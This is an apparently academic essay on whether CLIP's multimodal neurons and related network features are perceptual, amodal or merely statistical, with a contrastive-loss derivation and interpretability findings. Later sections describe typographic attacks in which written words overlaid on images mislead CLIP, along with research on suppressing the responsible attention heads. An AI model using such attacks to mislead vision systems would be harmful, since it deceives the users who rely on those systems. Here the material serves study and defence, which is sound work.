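Barsalou's own remarks on neural networks pose a difficulty for the grounded reading, though. In 1999 he discussed networks with a layer of hidden units between input and output. Training starts from small random weights, so the same input produces different hidden states in networks with different starting weights. Barsalou concluded that the relation between these states and perception is arbitrary, and that such networks often rest on the assumption of amodal symbols. By this standard, the spider unit would be arbitrary too, since nothing about spiders explains why neuron 244, rather than another, came to represent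 them.

The earlier test of arbitrariness would count almost every trained network as amodal before anyone had looked at what it learned, but the same paper has a more useful one based on similarity. Although the colour blue is more like green than red, the word "blue" is no more like the word "green" than it is like the word "red". If amodal symbols are arbitrary in the way words are, similarities between them should not follow similarities in perception. Random starting weights might determine which unit responds to spiders, but they would not prevent the network from representing spiders and scorpions in similar ways. By 2016, Barsalou was treating compression as an alternative to amodal symbols because it preserves information about examples, and he mentioned neural networks as systems that compress.

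A format can carry information about perception without being perceptual. For example, the sentence "spiders have eight thin legs" describes how spiders look, but its format is linguistic. If a researcher could read a spider's shape from a network's state, that would show that the state contains information about the shape, which an amodalist could accept.

### The re-enactment prediction

The grounded view differs in its claim about what happens after the shared unit becomes active. If concepts are simulators, the word "spider" should activate the unit that pictures also activate and then bring back some of the states that pictures of spiders normally cause. Those states should also contribute to the thinker's performance, so removing them should impair at least some thinking about spiders.

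The second part of the prediction matters more than the first, because Mahon and Caramazza's by-product account also allows for activity in perceptual areas. The task also matters, because if losing visual states only affects answers about the exact curve of a spider's legs, Machery can attribute that to offloading. A better test would use a question that should be answerable from an amodal concept alone, such as whether spiders are animals.

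The difficulty is that the grounded theory allows many exceptions. Barsalou accepts that action verbs do not always activate motor areas, because context determines which parts of a concept become active. He suggests that patients with motor damage may still understand such verbs by using visual knowledge of movement or knowledge of how words go together. A hierarchy of convergence zones could also produce many combinations of lost and spared abilities, depending on where the damage is.

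Machery complained that multimodal systems mimic amodal ones and that nobody has explained how to tell them apart. He was discussing the sense of number, but his complaint applies even more clearly to convergence zones. If a picture and a word activate the same area, that area could be a convergence zone. If they activate different areas, those could be separate perceptual records. The loss of a whole concept could result from damage to a zone, and the loss of only its visual part from damage to a visual area. Each explanation is reasonable, but a theory that can use all of them may be able to explain any result.

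Part of Barsalou's reply is that amodal theories have the same fault. In 1999 he argued that they could explain any finding afterwards but predicted little in advance. For example, people take longer to imagine rotating an object through a larger angle. This is expected if they simulate seeing the object turn, but an amodal theory needs an extra assumption to explain it. In 2016 he complained that amodalists count every failed prediction of grounded cognition as a success for their own view, without direct evidence for amodal symbols. Both criticisms are fair, but they do not make the grounded view easier to test.

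He also predicts that significant damage to a modality should have some effect on conceptual thought, provided that the tests are sensitive and researchers control for compensation from other senses, association areas and language. This prediction could fail, which answers the complaint in principle, but it is very hard to rule out every form of compensation in a patient, so a grounded theorist can nearly always appeal to one that the researchers missed. In a network, an experimenter can delete the visual features and then search for other features that take over their function, which makes it harder to defend the theory by appealing to undetected compensation.

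Barsalou now puts less emphasis on format than participants in the older debate did. He says grounded researchers have mainly claimed that thinking reuses the systems of perception, whatever format those systems have. He still expects the representations used in thinking to have a modality-specific character, because areas for vision and hearing have evolved to perform different computations. But if reuse is the main claim, a network could in principle satisfy it with representations that an amodalist would call symbols, as long as it also used them for perception.

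### Which networks could re-enact

Whether a network could meet the prediction depends first on its design. In an image encoder that only classifies, signals travel in one direction, from the pixels through the layers to a label or summary. Activating the spider unit near the end can't reactivate the detectors for edges and legs in earlier layers, because no connections lead back to them. Researchers can work backwards to construct an image that strongly activates the unit, but the encoder doesn't use that image. So the spider unit in CLIP's image encoder can't be the top of a simulator in Barsalou's full sense. At most, it could retain a compressed trace of appearance, or become active along with other late units that retain one.

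A model that also generates images is a better candidate for grounded cognition, since it can turn its internal states back into something like pixels. But the ability to draw a spider on request would not be enough, because someone who can draw a spider may not need to imagine one to say that it is an animal. The relevant test would use a text question about spiders that doesn't request a picture. Researchers would check whether the question reactivates states that images of spiders normally cause, then delete those states to see whether the answers get worse.

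The result would also depend on the model's architecture. If a language model sends descriptions to a separate image generator, deleting the generator would change the language model's answers only if it normally receives the generated image as input. Using the image that way, for example to check whether a piece of furniture would fit through a door, would resemble Machery's offloading more than Barsalou's simulation. A model that processes and produces both text and images in the same layers is a fairer test of re-enactment, because its text answers could reuse the states that serve vision. Shared layers don't guarantee this reuse, since training might still keep the two kinds of processing separate.

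A model trained only on text has no visual states to reactivate. Barsalou does allow that people can think with words, using them as placeholders for quick answers and filling them out with simulations when they need more. He counts these verbal representations as modal because people hear, see and pronounce words. A text-only model lacks even these experiences of words, since it receives "spider" as one or more numbered tokens without a sound or a shape. It may learn a good deal from descriptions about how things look, as people blind from birth do, but it could only reactivate states that text produced. If such a model can think about spiders at all, it does so without re-enacting the sight of one. A grounded theorist can accept this by saying that the theory concerns human concepts, or by denying that the model has the concept SPIDER. That denial needs a reason other than the missing visual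 states, or it assumes that concepts must be grounded.

### Positions between the two

Several philosophers have sought a middle position. Martínez Manrique cites Michel (2021) for the view that the distinction between modal and amodal is unsustainable as a dichotomy and should be treated as a matter of degree. This makes sense if a concept is a layered network, with one node at the top and increasingly detailed perceptual information below. Someone can solve a syllogism about spiders with little more than the top node, treating the word as a placeholder. Deciding whether a spider would fit through a keyhole requires more information from the lower layers, so the same concept would look amodal in the first task and modal in the second.

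This proposal suits artificial networks well because researchers could count how many appearance features accompany the spider feature in each task. But it does not settle the original disagreement. An amodalist thinks the top node can sometimes be sufficient on its own, while on a grounded view it always depends on lower levels. Someone who accepts a graded scale still has to find out whether any concept reaches its amodal end.

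Martínez Manrique also mentions Calzavarini (2021), who defends a supramodal view of the brain, and Borghi and colleagues (2023), who defend a more thoroughly modality-based one. Calzavarini's view suggests that the spider unit is a single representation that serves several senses, while Borghi and colleagues' view suggests that it still carries the influence of particular senses. Researchers could decide between the two by removing one sense's contribution and looking at the effects.

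Guy Dove proposes pluralism, the view that concrete concepts such as SPIDER are modal and abstract ones such as DEMOCRACY are amodal. He distinguishes the problem of generalising beyond particular experiences from the problem of representing things nobody can perceive. Barsalou's account of stripes and triangles addresses the first problem. For the second, grounded theorists often appeal to inner states or to words, which people do perceive. Dove replies that thought can use words in a disembodied way, since the sound of "democracy" has nothing to do with democracy. Martínez Manrique finds the argument from abstract concepts inconclusive without a clearer account of how perception contributes to language processing.

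Machery raises a different objection, that evidence can conflict even within one domain. Some findings about action concepts suggest a motor format and others an amodal one, so dividing concepts by subject does not resolve the conflict. People might instead have two concepts of the same thing, one perceptual and one amodal, but he considers that extravagant. Researchers could test pluralism in a network by suppressing features that depend on images and comparing its answers to questions about spiders and about democracy. If only the answers about spiders got worse, Dove's division would have some support. If some answers about spiders got worse and others did not, the results would fit a graded account better.

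## The case that shared features only record shared statistics

On the statistical reading, the spider unit can be explained without symbols or simulators. When people see spiders, they photograph them, write captions containing "spider" and, in France, write sentences containing "araignée". Pictures, captions and translations come from the same events, so they occur in similar patterns. A network that compresses those patterns will treat the picture and the word alike, and on this view, calling the unit a "concept" explains nothing further.

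This argument applies most easily to CLIP. A photograph of a spider and a photograph of a sign reading "spider" both tend to have captions containing that word, so the image encoder has to represent them in partly similar ways to match them with their captions. The unit's response to Spider-Man also fits, since his name puts "spider" into the captions of his pictures. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, likewise describe such models as giving related images and texts similar vectors because they tend to occur together in the training data.

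This does not explain why a network trained only on pictures should resemble one trained only on text, because neither received pictures paired with captions. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical argument for why it might. They think networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of things on a cave wall. A deflationist can accept the mathematical argument without accepting the Platonist interpretation.

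### From contrastive loss to mutual information

The argument concerns an idealised world made up of a sequence of separate events. Each event can be observed in several modalities, for example as a photograph or a word. Observations in each modality map one to one onto events, so the same event always produces the same photograph, and different events always produce different ones. The learner sees only observations in one modality, never the events themselves.

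It trains on pairs of observations. In a positive pair, the two observations occurred close together in time. In a negative pair, they were drawn at random and independently. The learner assigns each observation a a vector f(a), and scores a pair by the inner product of its two vectors, g = f(a)·f(b), which is what one gets by multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the results. The function σ(g) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) turns the score into a probability that the pair is positive. If a share p of the training pairs is positive, the contrastive loss is

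L = p · E₊[−ln σ(g)] + (1 − p) · E₋[−ln(1 − σ(g))]

E₊ is the average over positive pairs, and E₋ is the average over negative ones. Each term is large when the learner gives the right answer a low probability.

To see which scores minimise the loss, take a single pair of observations, a and b. Let P(a) and P(b) be their overall probabilities, and P(a,b) the probability that two observations made close together are a and b. The pair then turns up as a positive pair with probability p·P(a,b), and as a negative pair with probability (1 − p)·P(a)·P(b). The loss is lowest when σ(g) equals the true share of positives among all appearances of this pair. Since the odds σ(g)/(1 − σ(g)) are equal to eᵍ, the best score is the logarithm of the true odds:

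f(a)·f(b) = ln [P(a,b) / (P(a)·P(b))] + ln [p / (1 − p)]

The first term is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. It is zero if they occur together as often as chance would predict, positive if more often, and negative if less often. The second term is the same for all pairs. Huh and colleagues show that another common loss, which trains the learner to pick an observation's real neighbour from among unrelated ones, also leads to pointwise mutual information, up to a constant and a change of scale.

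The last step uses the one-to-one assumption that every event has exactly one photograph and exactly one word. Two photographs then occur together with the same probability as the two events they show, and so do the words for those events. The mutual information is therefore the same in both modalities, so a network trained on photographs and a network trained on words will have the same kernel (the table of similarities between all pairs of items), apart from the constant.

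### A world with four events

A hypothetical world has only four events, each with probability 0.25: the appearance of a beach, the sea, a desk or a lamp. Beach and sea are partners, and so are desk and lamp. The joint probability of an event with itself is 0.10, with its partner also 0.10, and with each of the other two 0.025, which adds up to 0.25. If events occurred independently, every pair would have a probability of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Beach and sea therefore occur together 1.6 times as often as they would by chance, and beach and desk only 0.4 times as often. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, which gives the following table of mutual information.

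| | Beach | Sea | Desk | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| Sea | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| Desk | −0.92 | −0.92 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Lamp | −0.92 | −0.92 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Photographs and words both produce this table. Whether a network can reproduce it exactly depends on the constant. If five of every nine training pairs are positive, the constant is ln 1.25, or 0.22, and the entries become about 0.69 and −0.69. The network then needs only one number per item, 0.83 for beach and sea and −0.83 for desk and lamp.

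But if half the pairs are positive, the constant is zero and no vectors fit the table exactly. The inner product of the beach vector with itself would have to be 0.47, and so would that of the desk vector with itself. Two vectors of that length can't have an inner product below −0.47, but the table requires −0.92. Huh and colleagues prove that an exact fit is possible if, roughly, events recur often enough and all pairs of different events have nearly the same mutual information. They call this condition somewhat strict, but expect networks to converge even without an exact fit.

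In this world the learner gives beach and sea the same vector, because they occur in exactly the same contexts. Anyone who has the concepts BEACH and SEA can tell the two apart, so neither network would have either concept, even though the two networks would agree perfectly. Real networks do distinguish beaches from the sea, but the deflationist can attribute this to richer statistics. For example, real beaches occur with towels and sandcastles, and the open sea with ships.

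Huh and colleagues also tested the idea on real data. They counted how often pairs of colours occurred within four pixels of each other in a collection of small photographs, computed the mutual information, and placed colours with high mutual information close together. This arrangement roughly matched a standard colour space, designed so that distance reflects how different two colours look to people, and so did the arrangement of 20 colour words in two language models. The photograph half of the experiment used only a table of counts, with no neural network. This is good evidence for the deflationist, since nobody would say that a table of counts has the concept RED.

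### When one word covers two things

The one-to-one assumption does not hold for real pictures and words. Suppose that the language of the four-event world has one word, "furnishing", for both desk and lamp. The word has probability 0.5. It occurs near itself with probability 0.4, which is again 1.6 times the chance rate, and near "beach" with probability 0.05, again 0.4 times the chance rate. The entries are still 0.47 and −0.92, but the table now has three rows instead of four. The photograph still determines the word, but "furnishing" leaves open whether the photograph shows a desk or a lamp. An event carries two bits of information, while a word carries only 1.5 on average.

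Merging desk and lamp into "furnishing" preserves the similarities only because desk and lamp had identical rows. Suppose instead that desks tend to appear with other desks and lamps with other lamps, so that each has a joint probability of 0.15 with itself and 0.05 with the other. For photographs, the entry for desk with desk rises to ln 2.4 = 0.88, and the entry for desk with lamp falls to ln 0.8 = −0.22. The entry for "furnishing" with itself is still ln 1.6 = 0.47, because 1.6 is the average of 2.4 and 0.8. The network trained on words has one value where the network trained on photographs has two, and training on more pairs of words would not restore the difference.

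Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof holds strictly only when observations map one to one onto events. Language may not be able to convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Touch can convey the shape of an object but not its colour. Huh and colleagues suggest that representations learned from a poorer source of information will match those learned from a richer one only up to a limit, set by how much information the two sources share and by the capacity of each network. In a preliminary test, image vectors matched vectors for long captions better than vectors for short ones. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that measured agreement falls when one picture can have several valid captions or one caption several pictures.

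None of this counts against the deflationary reading. If shared statistics are the whole explanation, agreement between modalities should stop where the shared information stops. The evidence is a bigger problem for the stronger hypothesis that networks converge on a single model of reality, and researchers still dispute what the networks have in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, find that only local neighbourhoods clearly match, while *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also reports some global agreement.

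### Does "only" follow?

The derivation explains why a picture and a word might have matching similarities to other things. The deflationist's further claim that the network only records statistics does not follow from this.

The derivation determines inner products but not the vectors themselves. Rotating all of a network's vectors together leaves every inner product unchanged, so two networks could have identical kernels even if one has a single unit for seaside things and the other spreads the same distinction over a hundred units. The derivation does not even predict that a spider unit should exist, so we can't use it to infer what format such a unit has.

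Both of the other readings are compatible with a statistical origin. Barsalou's convergence zones record co-occurrence, since they register which perceptual detectors are active together. An amodalist can hold, as Martínez Manrique noted, that concepts come from experience but end up amodal. The statistics do count against one element of the classical view, the arbitrariness of symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a language model's vectors are not arbitrary in this respect, because patterns in the text determine which vectors lie close together.

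The deflationist's claim also depends on which statistics are meant. The mutual information of two words is the same in either order, so a network that recorded nothing else could not distinguish "the spider frightened the cat" from "the cat frightened the spider". Language models usually can. They are trained to predict the next token from a long context, so the proof does not strictly cover them, though Huh and colleagues cite work suggesting that predictive training also captures co-occurrence. The deflationist can correctly reply that word order is a statistic too. But if every regularity in the data counts as a statistic, then the claim that a network learns "only statistics" does not rule out anything it could learn from data.

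People also learn from correlations. In the seventeenth century William Molyneux asked whether someone born blind who gained sight could recognise by eye the shapes they knew by touch. Huh and colleagues think the answer is "not immediately", and cite a 2011 study in which children blind from birth learned to do so quickly once they could see. If so, people learn at least some links between the look and the feel of a shape from experience of both, yet these children still seem to have a concept of a cube. Some of human thought may not come from correlations, though, since the newborns who matched four sounds with four objects had had very little time to learn any.

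Comparisons of networks with brains provide limited evidence here. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and concluded that brains and language models may share abstract structure, possibly because both have to extract structure from the same kinds of input. But 22 of the studies fitted a linear map from a model's activations to brain activity and measured how well it predicted the scans. A good prediction shows that the two are correlated, but not that the brain acquired its representations by counting which things occur together.

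The way a feature was learned can't disqualify it from being a concept, because the same standard would rule out many human concepts. The deflationist needs some other difference between a record of statistics and a concept, and the best candidate is that a concept is about something.

### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that this would be almost no knowledge, because any collection with enough things in it can be arranged to have a given structure. If we know that the world has a certain structure, but not which relations make it up, we know little more than how many things there are.

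The same problem arises for the four-event table. Two red playing cards and two black ones fit its structure just as well as beach, sea, desk and lamp. Even if we know that the rows stand for those four events, the table does not determine which row stands for which event. Eight of the 24 ways to assign the rows fit perfectly, because swapping beach with sea, desk with lamp, or the seaside pair with the indoor pair leaves the structure unchanged. A second network that has learned the same table from words does not help, since its table has the same symmetries.

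A realistic table with thousands of items would have far fewer symmetries, and there might be only one good way to match it to a given list of things in the world. This is a reasonable reply to the puzzle about rows, but it doesn't answer Newman's objection, because it depends on the assumption that the rows stand for things in the world and the entries for how often those things occur together. In their derivation, Huh and colleagues even allow an event to be just an index that links observations, with no physical meaning.

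Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the objection. They think language models have internal structures that mirror parts of the world, such as the relations between colours, but deny that mirroring is enough for reference, because such mappings are trivially easy to find. The only exceptions they consider are words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely in their relations to other expressions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the same complaint about the Platonic hypothesis, that similar organisation in different systems provides no criterion for what their representations are about.

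This gives the deflationist a better argument than the one from learning, but it also causes trouble for the other two readings. A symbol does not refer to spiders merely because it combines with other symbols by rules. Linking it to perceptual states does not help by itself, since that only connects one representation to another. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything its wearer senses and does over a lifetime. A network trained to predict such recordings from millions of people would learn very detailed links between words, sights, sounds and movements. Yet it would still have learned from recordings, as a language model does, and we would still need to explain what makes its states about the world. Adding modalities does not remove this problem, so finding that a feature is multimodal does not show that it refers to anything.

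### Reference from learned function

Their solution adds two conditions beyond structure. According to the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), a state refers to something in the world if it stands in a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that an item's function, in this sense, is what it was selected for. Some neurons in the visual cortex, for example, have the function of detecting edges because evolution favoured them for responding to edges. When such a neuron fires when no edge is present, it misrepresents the scene.

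Language models can meet the condition about causes indirectly, because people who had encountered spiders wrote much of what the models learn about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to how most people come to think about enriched uranium, which they know only from what others have said or written. Few would deny that their thoughts are about uranium.

The condition about selection is harder to meet. A model trained to predict text succeeds when it predicts the right token, which is a standard within language. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on the further training that chatbots receive. In a common form, people rank a model's answers by criteria that include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Whether an answer is truthful depends on the world. If a spider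 feature persisted through this training because it helped the model answer correctly that spiders have eight legs, it would have the function of carrying information about spiders. In a blog post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add, more tentatively, that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. For example, a model trained to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the position on the board, because tracking it improves the predictions.

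If this is right, the deflationist is wrong to treat recording statistics and being about spiders as alternatives. A state can do both, because what it refers to depends on what the record was selected to do. This account is similar to Beckmann and Queloz's account of how features can be mistaken, and neither requires a particular format. A map, a word and a simulator could each acquire a function through selection.

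The argument from fine-tuning has a weakness, which is that people rank answers by what they believe to be true. If most of them shared a false belief about spiders, the training would favour a state that tracked the belief over one that tracked the facts. Where belief and fact agree, as they usually do about the number of a spider's legs, the training history is consistent with the state having either function. Instructing people to reward truthful answers doesn't settle the matter, because the instruction affects the model only through the rankings. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that reference is the kind of grounding that matters, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

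It is also uncertain whether fine-tuning selects these features. A spider feature may well form earlier, while the model is learning to predict text, and survive fine-tuning only because nothing removes it. Experimenters could test this by deleting the feature before fine-tuning and checking whether it returns when the training includes questions about spiders but not otherwise. That result would be much stronger evidence that the feature has the function.

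It is harder to argue that CLIP's features refer to things in the world than that a chatbot's do, even though CLIP learns from photographs. Its training rewarded matching images with their captions, whether or not the captions were true. If every picture of a spider had been captioned "crab", the same training would have produced a unit that linked spiders with the word "crab". Because most captions are roughly accurate, one could argue that the spider unit was selected for carrying information about spiders, but one could also argue that it was selected for carrying information about which caption goes with which pixels. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model with pixel input needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns in pixels. On their account, a feature in a text-only chatbot could refer to spiders even if CLIP's unit, which responds to both pictures and printed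 words, did not.

Even a state that refers to something may not refer to what its label suggests. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the contents of a network's states are partly or wholly alien, because training favours whatever distinctions improve the network's performance, and these need not be the ones people draw. In the four-event world, for example, if the state with the value 0.83 has a function at all, it is to carry information about the seaside, which the language of that world has no word for.

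## What CLIP's multimodal neurons respond to

If a unit's content can differ from its label, the spider unit's responses to a photograph of a spider and the printed word "spider" are not enough to show what it represents. We also need to know what else activates it, how strongly, and whether it comes before or after the point where CLIP brings images and text together.

### Two encoders that meet at the end

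CLIP's image encoder and text encoder share no layers. Each turns its input into a unit vector, and CLIP scores how well a caption fits an image by taking the inner product of their vectors. During training on images and captions from the internet, a contrastive loss raised the scores of true pairs relative to mismatched ones.

The score lets CLIP classify images without further training. A user writes a caption for each possible answer, such as "an image of a spider" and "an image of a crab", and picks the caption that scores highest with the image.

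*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* focuses on a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder, which applies the same pattern detectors at every position in an image. The spider unit is in the last convolutional layer. After that layer, the encoder pools all positions into a single vector, which CLIP compares with the caption, so the unit receives no input from the text encoder. Captions influenced the unit only during training, by determining which changes to the image encoder would improve the match between image and caption.

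### From spiders to Spider-Man's enemies

Goh and colleagues used three main methods to find out what a neuron responds to. They looked at the dataset images that activated it most, and at the English words that activated it most when rendered as pictures. They also generated images by adjusting pixels until the neuron responded strongly. For a neuron with many triggers, this tends to produce jumbled images, so they added a term that steers the process towards a theme, such as faces or text.

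Goh et al. (2021) classified a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76 per cent to be interpretable, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 64 to 88. Another 18 per cent responded to several unrelated things, each of which made sense by itself, and they could not interpret the remaining 6 per cent. These figures measure how often people can find a theme in the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, not whether the neuron represents that theme.

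Goh and colleagues call one CLIP unit the Spider-Man neuron because it responds to photographs and drawings of the hero and to the name of his alter ego, Peter Parker. It also responds to the heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man comics and films. Most of the villains are not spiders and none is Spider-Man, so neither the concept SPIDER nor the concept SPIDER-MAN covers everything that activates the unit.

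A neuron's strongest examples may also not show what else it responds to. To study one neuron over its whole range, Goh and colleagues collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them into categories by hand, without seeing the activations. More than 90 per cent of the images that activated it by over 30 standard deviations related to Donald Trump, including caricatures and campaign slogans as well as photographs. The neuron also responded, more weakly, to people who had worked closely with Trump, such as Mike Pence. In a test with photographs of eleven public figures giving speeches, it generally responded more strongly to figures whom people would associate more closely with Trump.

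In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, this is good evidence of the neuron's specificity at its highest activations, but not of its sensitivity, because the method does not show how many pictures of Trump the neuron misses.

CLIP has no threshold that separates what the Trump neuron stands for from what it weakly associates with Trump. A defender of amodal symbols could set one at 30 standard deviations and call anything weaker mere association, just as thinking of Trump may remind people of Pence. But according to Goh and colleagues, most of the people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own, and a combination of related neurons represents them. The Trump neuron's weak response to Pence is part of how CLIP represents Pence, so later processing uses the association as content.

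Another neuron's apparent subject depends on how strongly it activates. Its strongest activations come from flags, country names and other national symbols of East Africa, but its moderate ones come mostly from pictures of people of African descent. Moderate activations are much more common than strong ones, so the strongest examples are as poor a guide to what this neuron usually responds to as they were for the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

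### A topic feature

Goh and colleagues worry that calling these neurons "concept neurons", a term neuroscientists have used for similar cells in the brain, would encourage people to overinterpret them. They prefer to think of a CLIP neuron as a visual version of the topic features that language models commonly develop, which are active whenever a text is about, say, sport or cooking. To match images with captions, CLIP must either drop such features from its text encoder or develop visual counterparts in its image encoder.

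Goh and colleagues call the result "inverse grounding" because an image encoder learned abstract categories from language, whereas many researchers hope to ground a language model by linking its words to pictures. The result fits poorly with the grounded reading. Barsalou's simulators begin with perception, and nothing in the appearance of a spider would lead a purely visual system to group it with a comic-book villain. Captions do link the two, as the statistical reading predicts. The training objective seems to matter less than the captions, because Goh and colleagues found similar features in a version of CLIP trained to predict text instead of matching it with images.

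Some neurons respond to topics related only by spelling. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues suspect that such neurons start from an overlap between words and then extend to pictures of each thing, though they have not ruled out coincidence. The same layer also contains neurons that detect letter patterns, including one for the ending "-ing" that tends to respond more strongly the fewer letters would have to change to produce that ending.

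CLIP also mixes spelling and meaning when it processes pictures of words. The nearest neighbours of "France" include "French" and "Paris" but also "Francis". An amodal symbol for France should be no closer to the name Francis than to any other man's name. A network that compresses whatever helps to predict captions need not separate similarity in spelling from similarity in meaning.

CLIP's difficulty with Arabic, Chinese and Japanese script is weaker evidence against amodal concepts than it may appear. OpenAI had filtered the training data to be in English, yet CLIP still learned some French, German and Indonesian words. Goh and colleagues suggest that more text in the Latin alphabet may have slipped through the filter, or that a network that already reads an alphabet may need fewer examples to learn another language written in it. On either explanation, a neuron responds only to forms that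 training has linked to its topic. Similarly, a person who can't read Arabic may still have an amodal concept of spiders, even though the Arabic word doesn't bring it to mind. The failure shows that CLIP's neurons are not independent of language in general, but it doesn't settle whether their format is amodal.

One experiment also involved the text encoder. Goh and colleagues identified the image neurons that contribute most to the score of captions such as "I am feeling bored". Boredom was roughly a relaxation neuron plus a grumpiness neuron, and jealousy was a success neuron plus the same grumpiness neuron. When they gave the image encoder a blank picture and artificially raised the most important neuron for each emotion, the score of the matching emotion word went up. This shows that the neurons affect how CLIP matches images with typed text, although activating a neuron strongly with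 nothing in the picture to cause it is as artificial as steering the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

### When a label outweighs the object

Goh and colleagues found that they could change how CLIP classified an image by putting written words in it, a technique now known as a typographic attack. When they superimposed the word "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 per cent and "meerkat" 0.2 per cent.

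They measured the effect on 1,000 photographs, placing each word at the same eight positions. The word "trash" made "waste container" the top answer for 95 per cent of the pictures while changing less than 8 per cent of the pixels. "Shark" produced "great white shark" for 62 per cent. These answers came from a simple classifier trained on the image encoder's activations, without the text encoder, so the confusion arises within the image encoder.

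The word "meow" changed CLIP's label to "Siamese cat" for 47 per cent of the pictures, and a row of dollar signs changed it to "piggy bank" for 36 per cent. Neither text names the object, so confusing a thing with its name doesn't fully describe the error. It seems that anything that often appears with a Siamese cat, in pictures or in captions, can count as evidence for one, which fits the statistical reading well.

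Whether CLIP has made a mistake by its own standard depends on what training selected its states for. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, that could be information about things or only about captions. The answer could be correct as a guess about a caption, since a person who posts a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written all over it may well mention the iPod.

The amodal reading can also partly account for the errors. If SPIDER is an amodal symbol, reading "spider" should activate it. A person who reads the word on a sign thinks of spiders but doesn't conclude that the sign is one, because the mind keeps track of whether the thought came from a word or an animal. CLIP's answer about the meerkat shows no sign of this distinction. The unit could still be a symbol, but the answer suggests that CLIP lacks one ability needed to apply a concept, which is telling an instance from a mention.

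Words can interfere with people's judgements too. In the Stroop effect, people are slower and less accurate at naming the colour of the letters when the word "red" appears in green. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP a similar task and found a very high error rate. People usually get the colour right after a delay, so the colour information must survive the interference. Experimenters can look inside CLIP to check whether it also keeps both the colour and the word.

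### Separating reading from seeing

*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) first tests whether CLIP's image encoder treats a printed word like the thing it names. Using only the image encoder, the researchers matched photographs with pictures of category names, such as a playground with a picture of the word "playground". They matched 15.6 per cent of photographs correctly in a set with 365 kinds of scene and 10.6 per cent in a set with 1,000 categories. Both results are far above chance, which is below 0.3 per cent, but well below the 37 and 57 per cent that CLIP achieved on the same photographs with typed names and its text encoder. The image encoder's representations of a printed word and a photograph of the same thing therefore have something in common, but not much.

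The next test used nonsense strings of three to eight random letters. Given a picture of a string, CLIP had to pick the matching typed string from 20,000 candidates. It succeeded for 76 per cent of real words and 62 per cent of nonsense strings, which were almost certainly not in its training data. So CLIP can recognise a string of letters without relying on its meaning.

Materzyńska and colleagues then trained two linear maps on CLIP's final vectors, one meant to keep only information about spelling and the other to keep everything else. They trained the second map to give a photograph the same vector with and without a word written across it, and not to match pictures of words with typed words.

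The spelling map worked best with 64 dimensions, out of the original 512. It improved the matching of pictures of words with typed words from 76 to 92 per cent, while object recognition fell from 57 to 0.2 per cent. With the map that removes spelling, word matching fell to about 1 per cent, but object recognition fell only to 50 per cent. This map also raised CLIP's accuracy from 49.4 to 77.2 per cent on 180 photographs of objects bearing wrong handwritten labels, though the researchers had trained it only on computer-generated text.

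CLIP's vector for a mislabelled object thus still contains a good deal of information about the object, even when the label determines the answer. The separation is imperfect, since removing spelling information also made CLIP somewhat worse at recognising ordinary objects. The researchers trained the maps to separate spelling information from visual information, so their success shows only that the two can be separated, not that CLIP itself ever uses them separately.

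Later work looked for where in the network CLIP recognizes written words. It used versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a transformer, which cuts the image into patches and collects information from them at a summary position. Small components called attention heads each select certain patches and copy information from them to that position. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the object and the word written on it could be identified from the summary position after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was almost absent in the early layers and rose steeply in the second half of the network.

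The rise followed a few heads that direct much of their attention to patches with text. In the smallest model, Hufe and colleagues selected 8 of 144 heads and stopped them from writing to the summary position. Accuracy on mislabelled objects went up in every model they tested, with hardly any loss on ordinary pictures. The smallest model's accuracy at recognising words fell from about 56 to 25 per cent. They could also raise or lower the written word's influence on the answer by raising or lowering the attention the selected heads gave to the patches. Blocking the heads gives stronger evidence about causes than the blank-picture experiment, because it removes something the network normally uses.

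In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied both where CLIP's attention heads attend and what they encode. They trained a sparse dictionary with separate features for each head in the last fifth of the layers. Some features respond to similar-looking pictures, such as photographs of Siamese cats. Others respond to pictures that have only similar lettering in common, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". One kind of feature clearly outnumbers the other in most heads, and Liu and colleagues leave intermediate heads unassigned.

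Researchers have tried all three methods on the same 180 mislabelled objects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after each intervention. The ordinary pictures come from 1,000 categories in the first row and 100 in the others, so only the changes are comparable across rows.

| Intervention | Mislabelled objects | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
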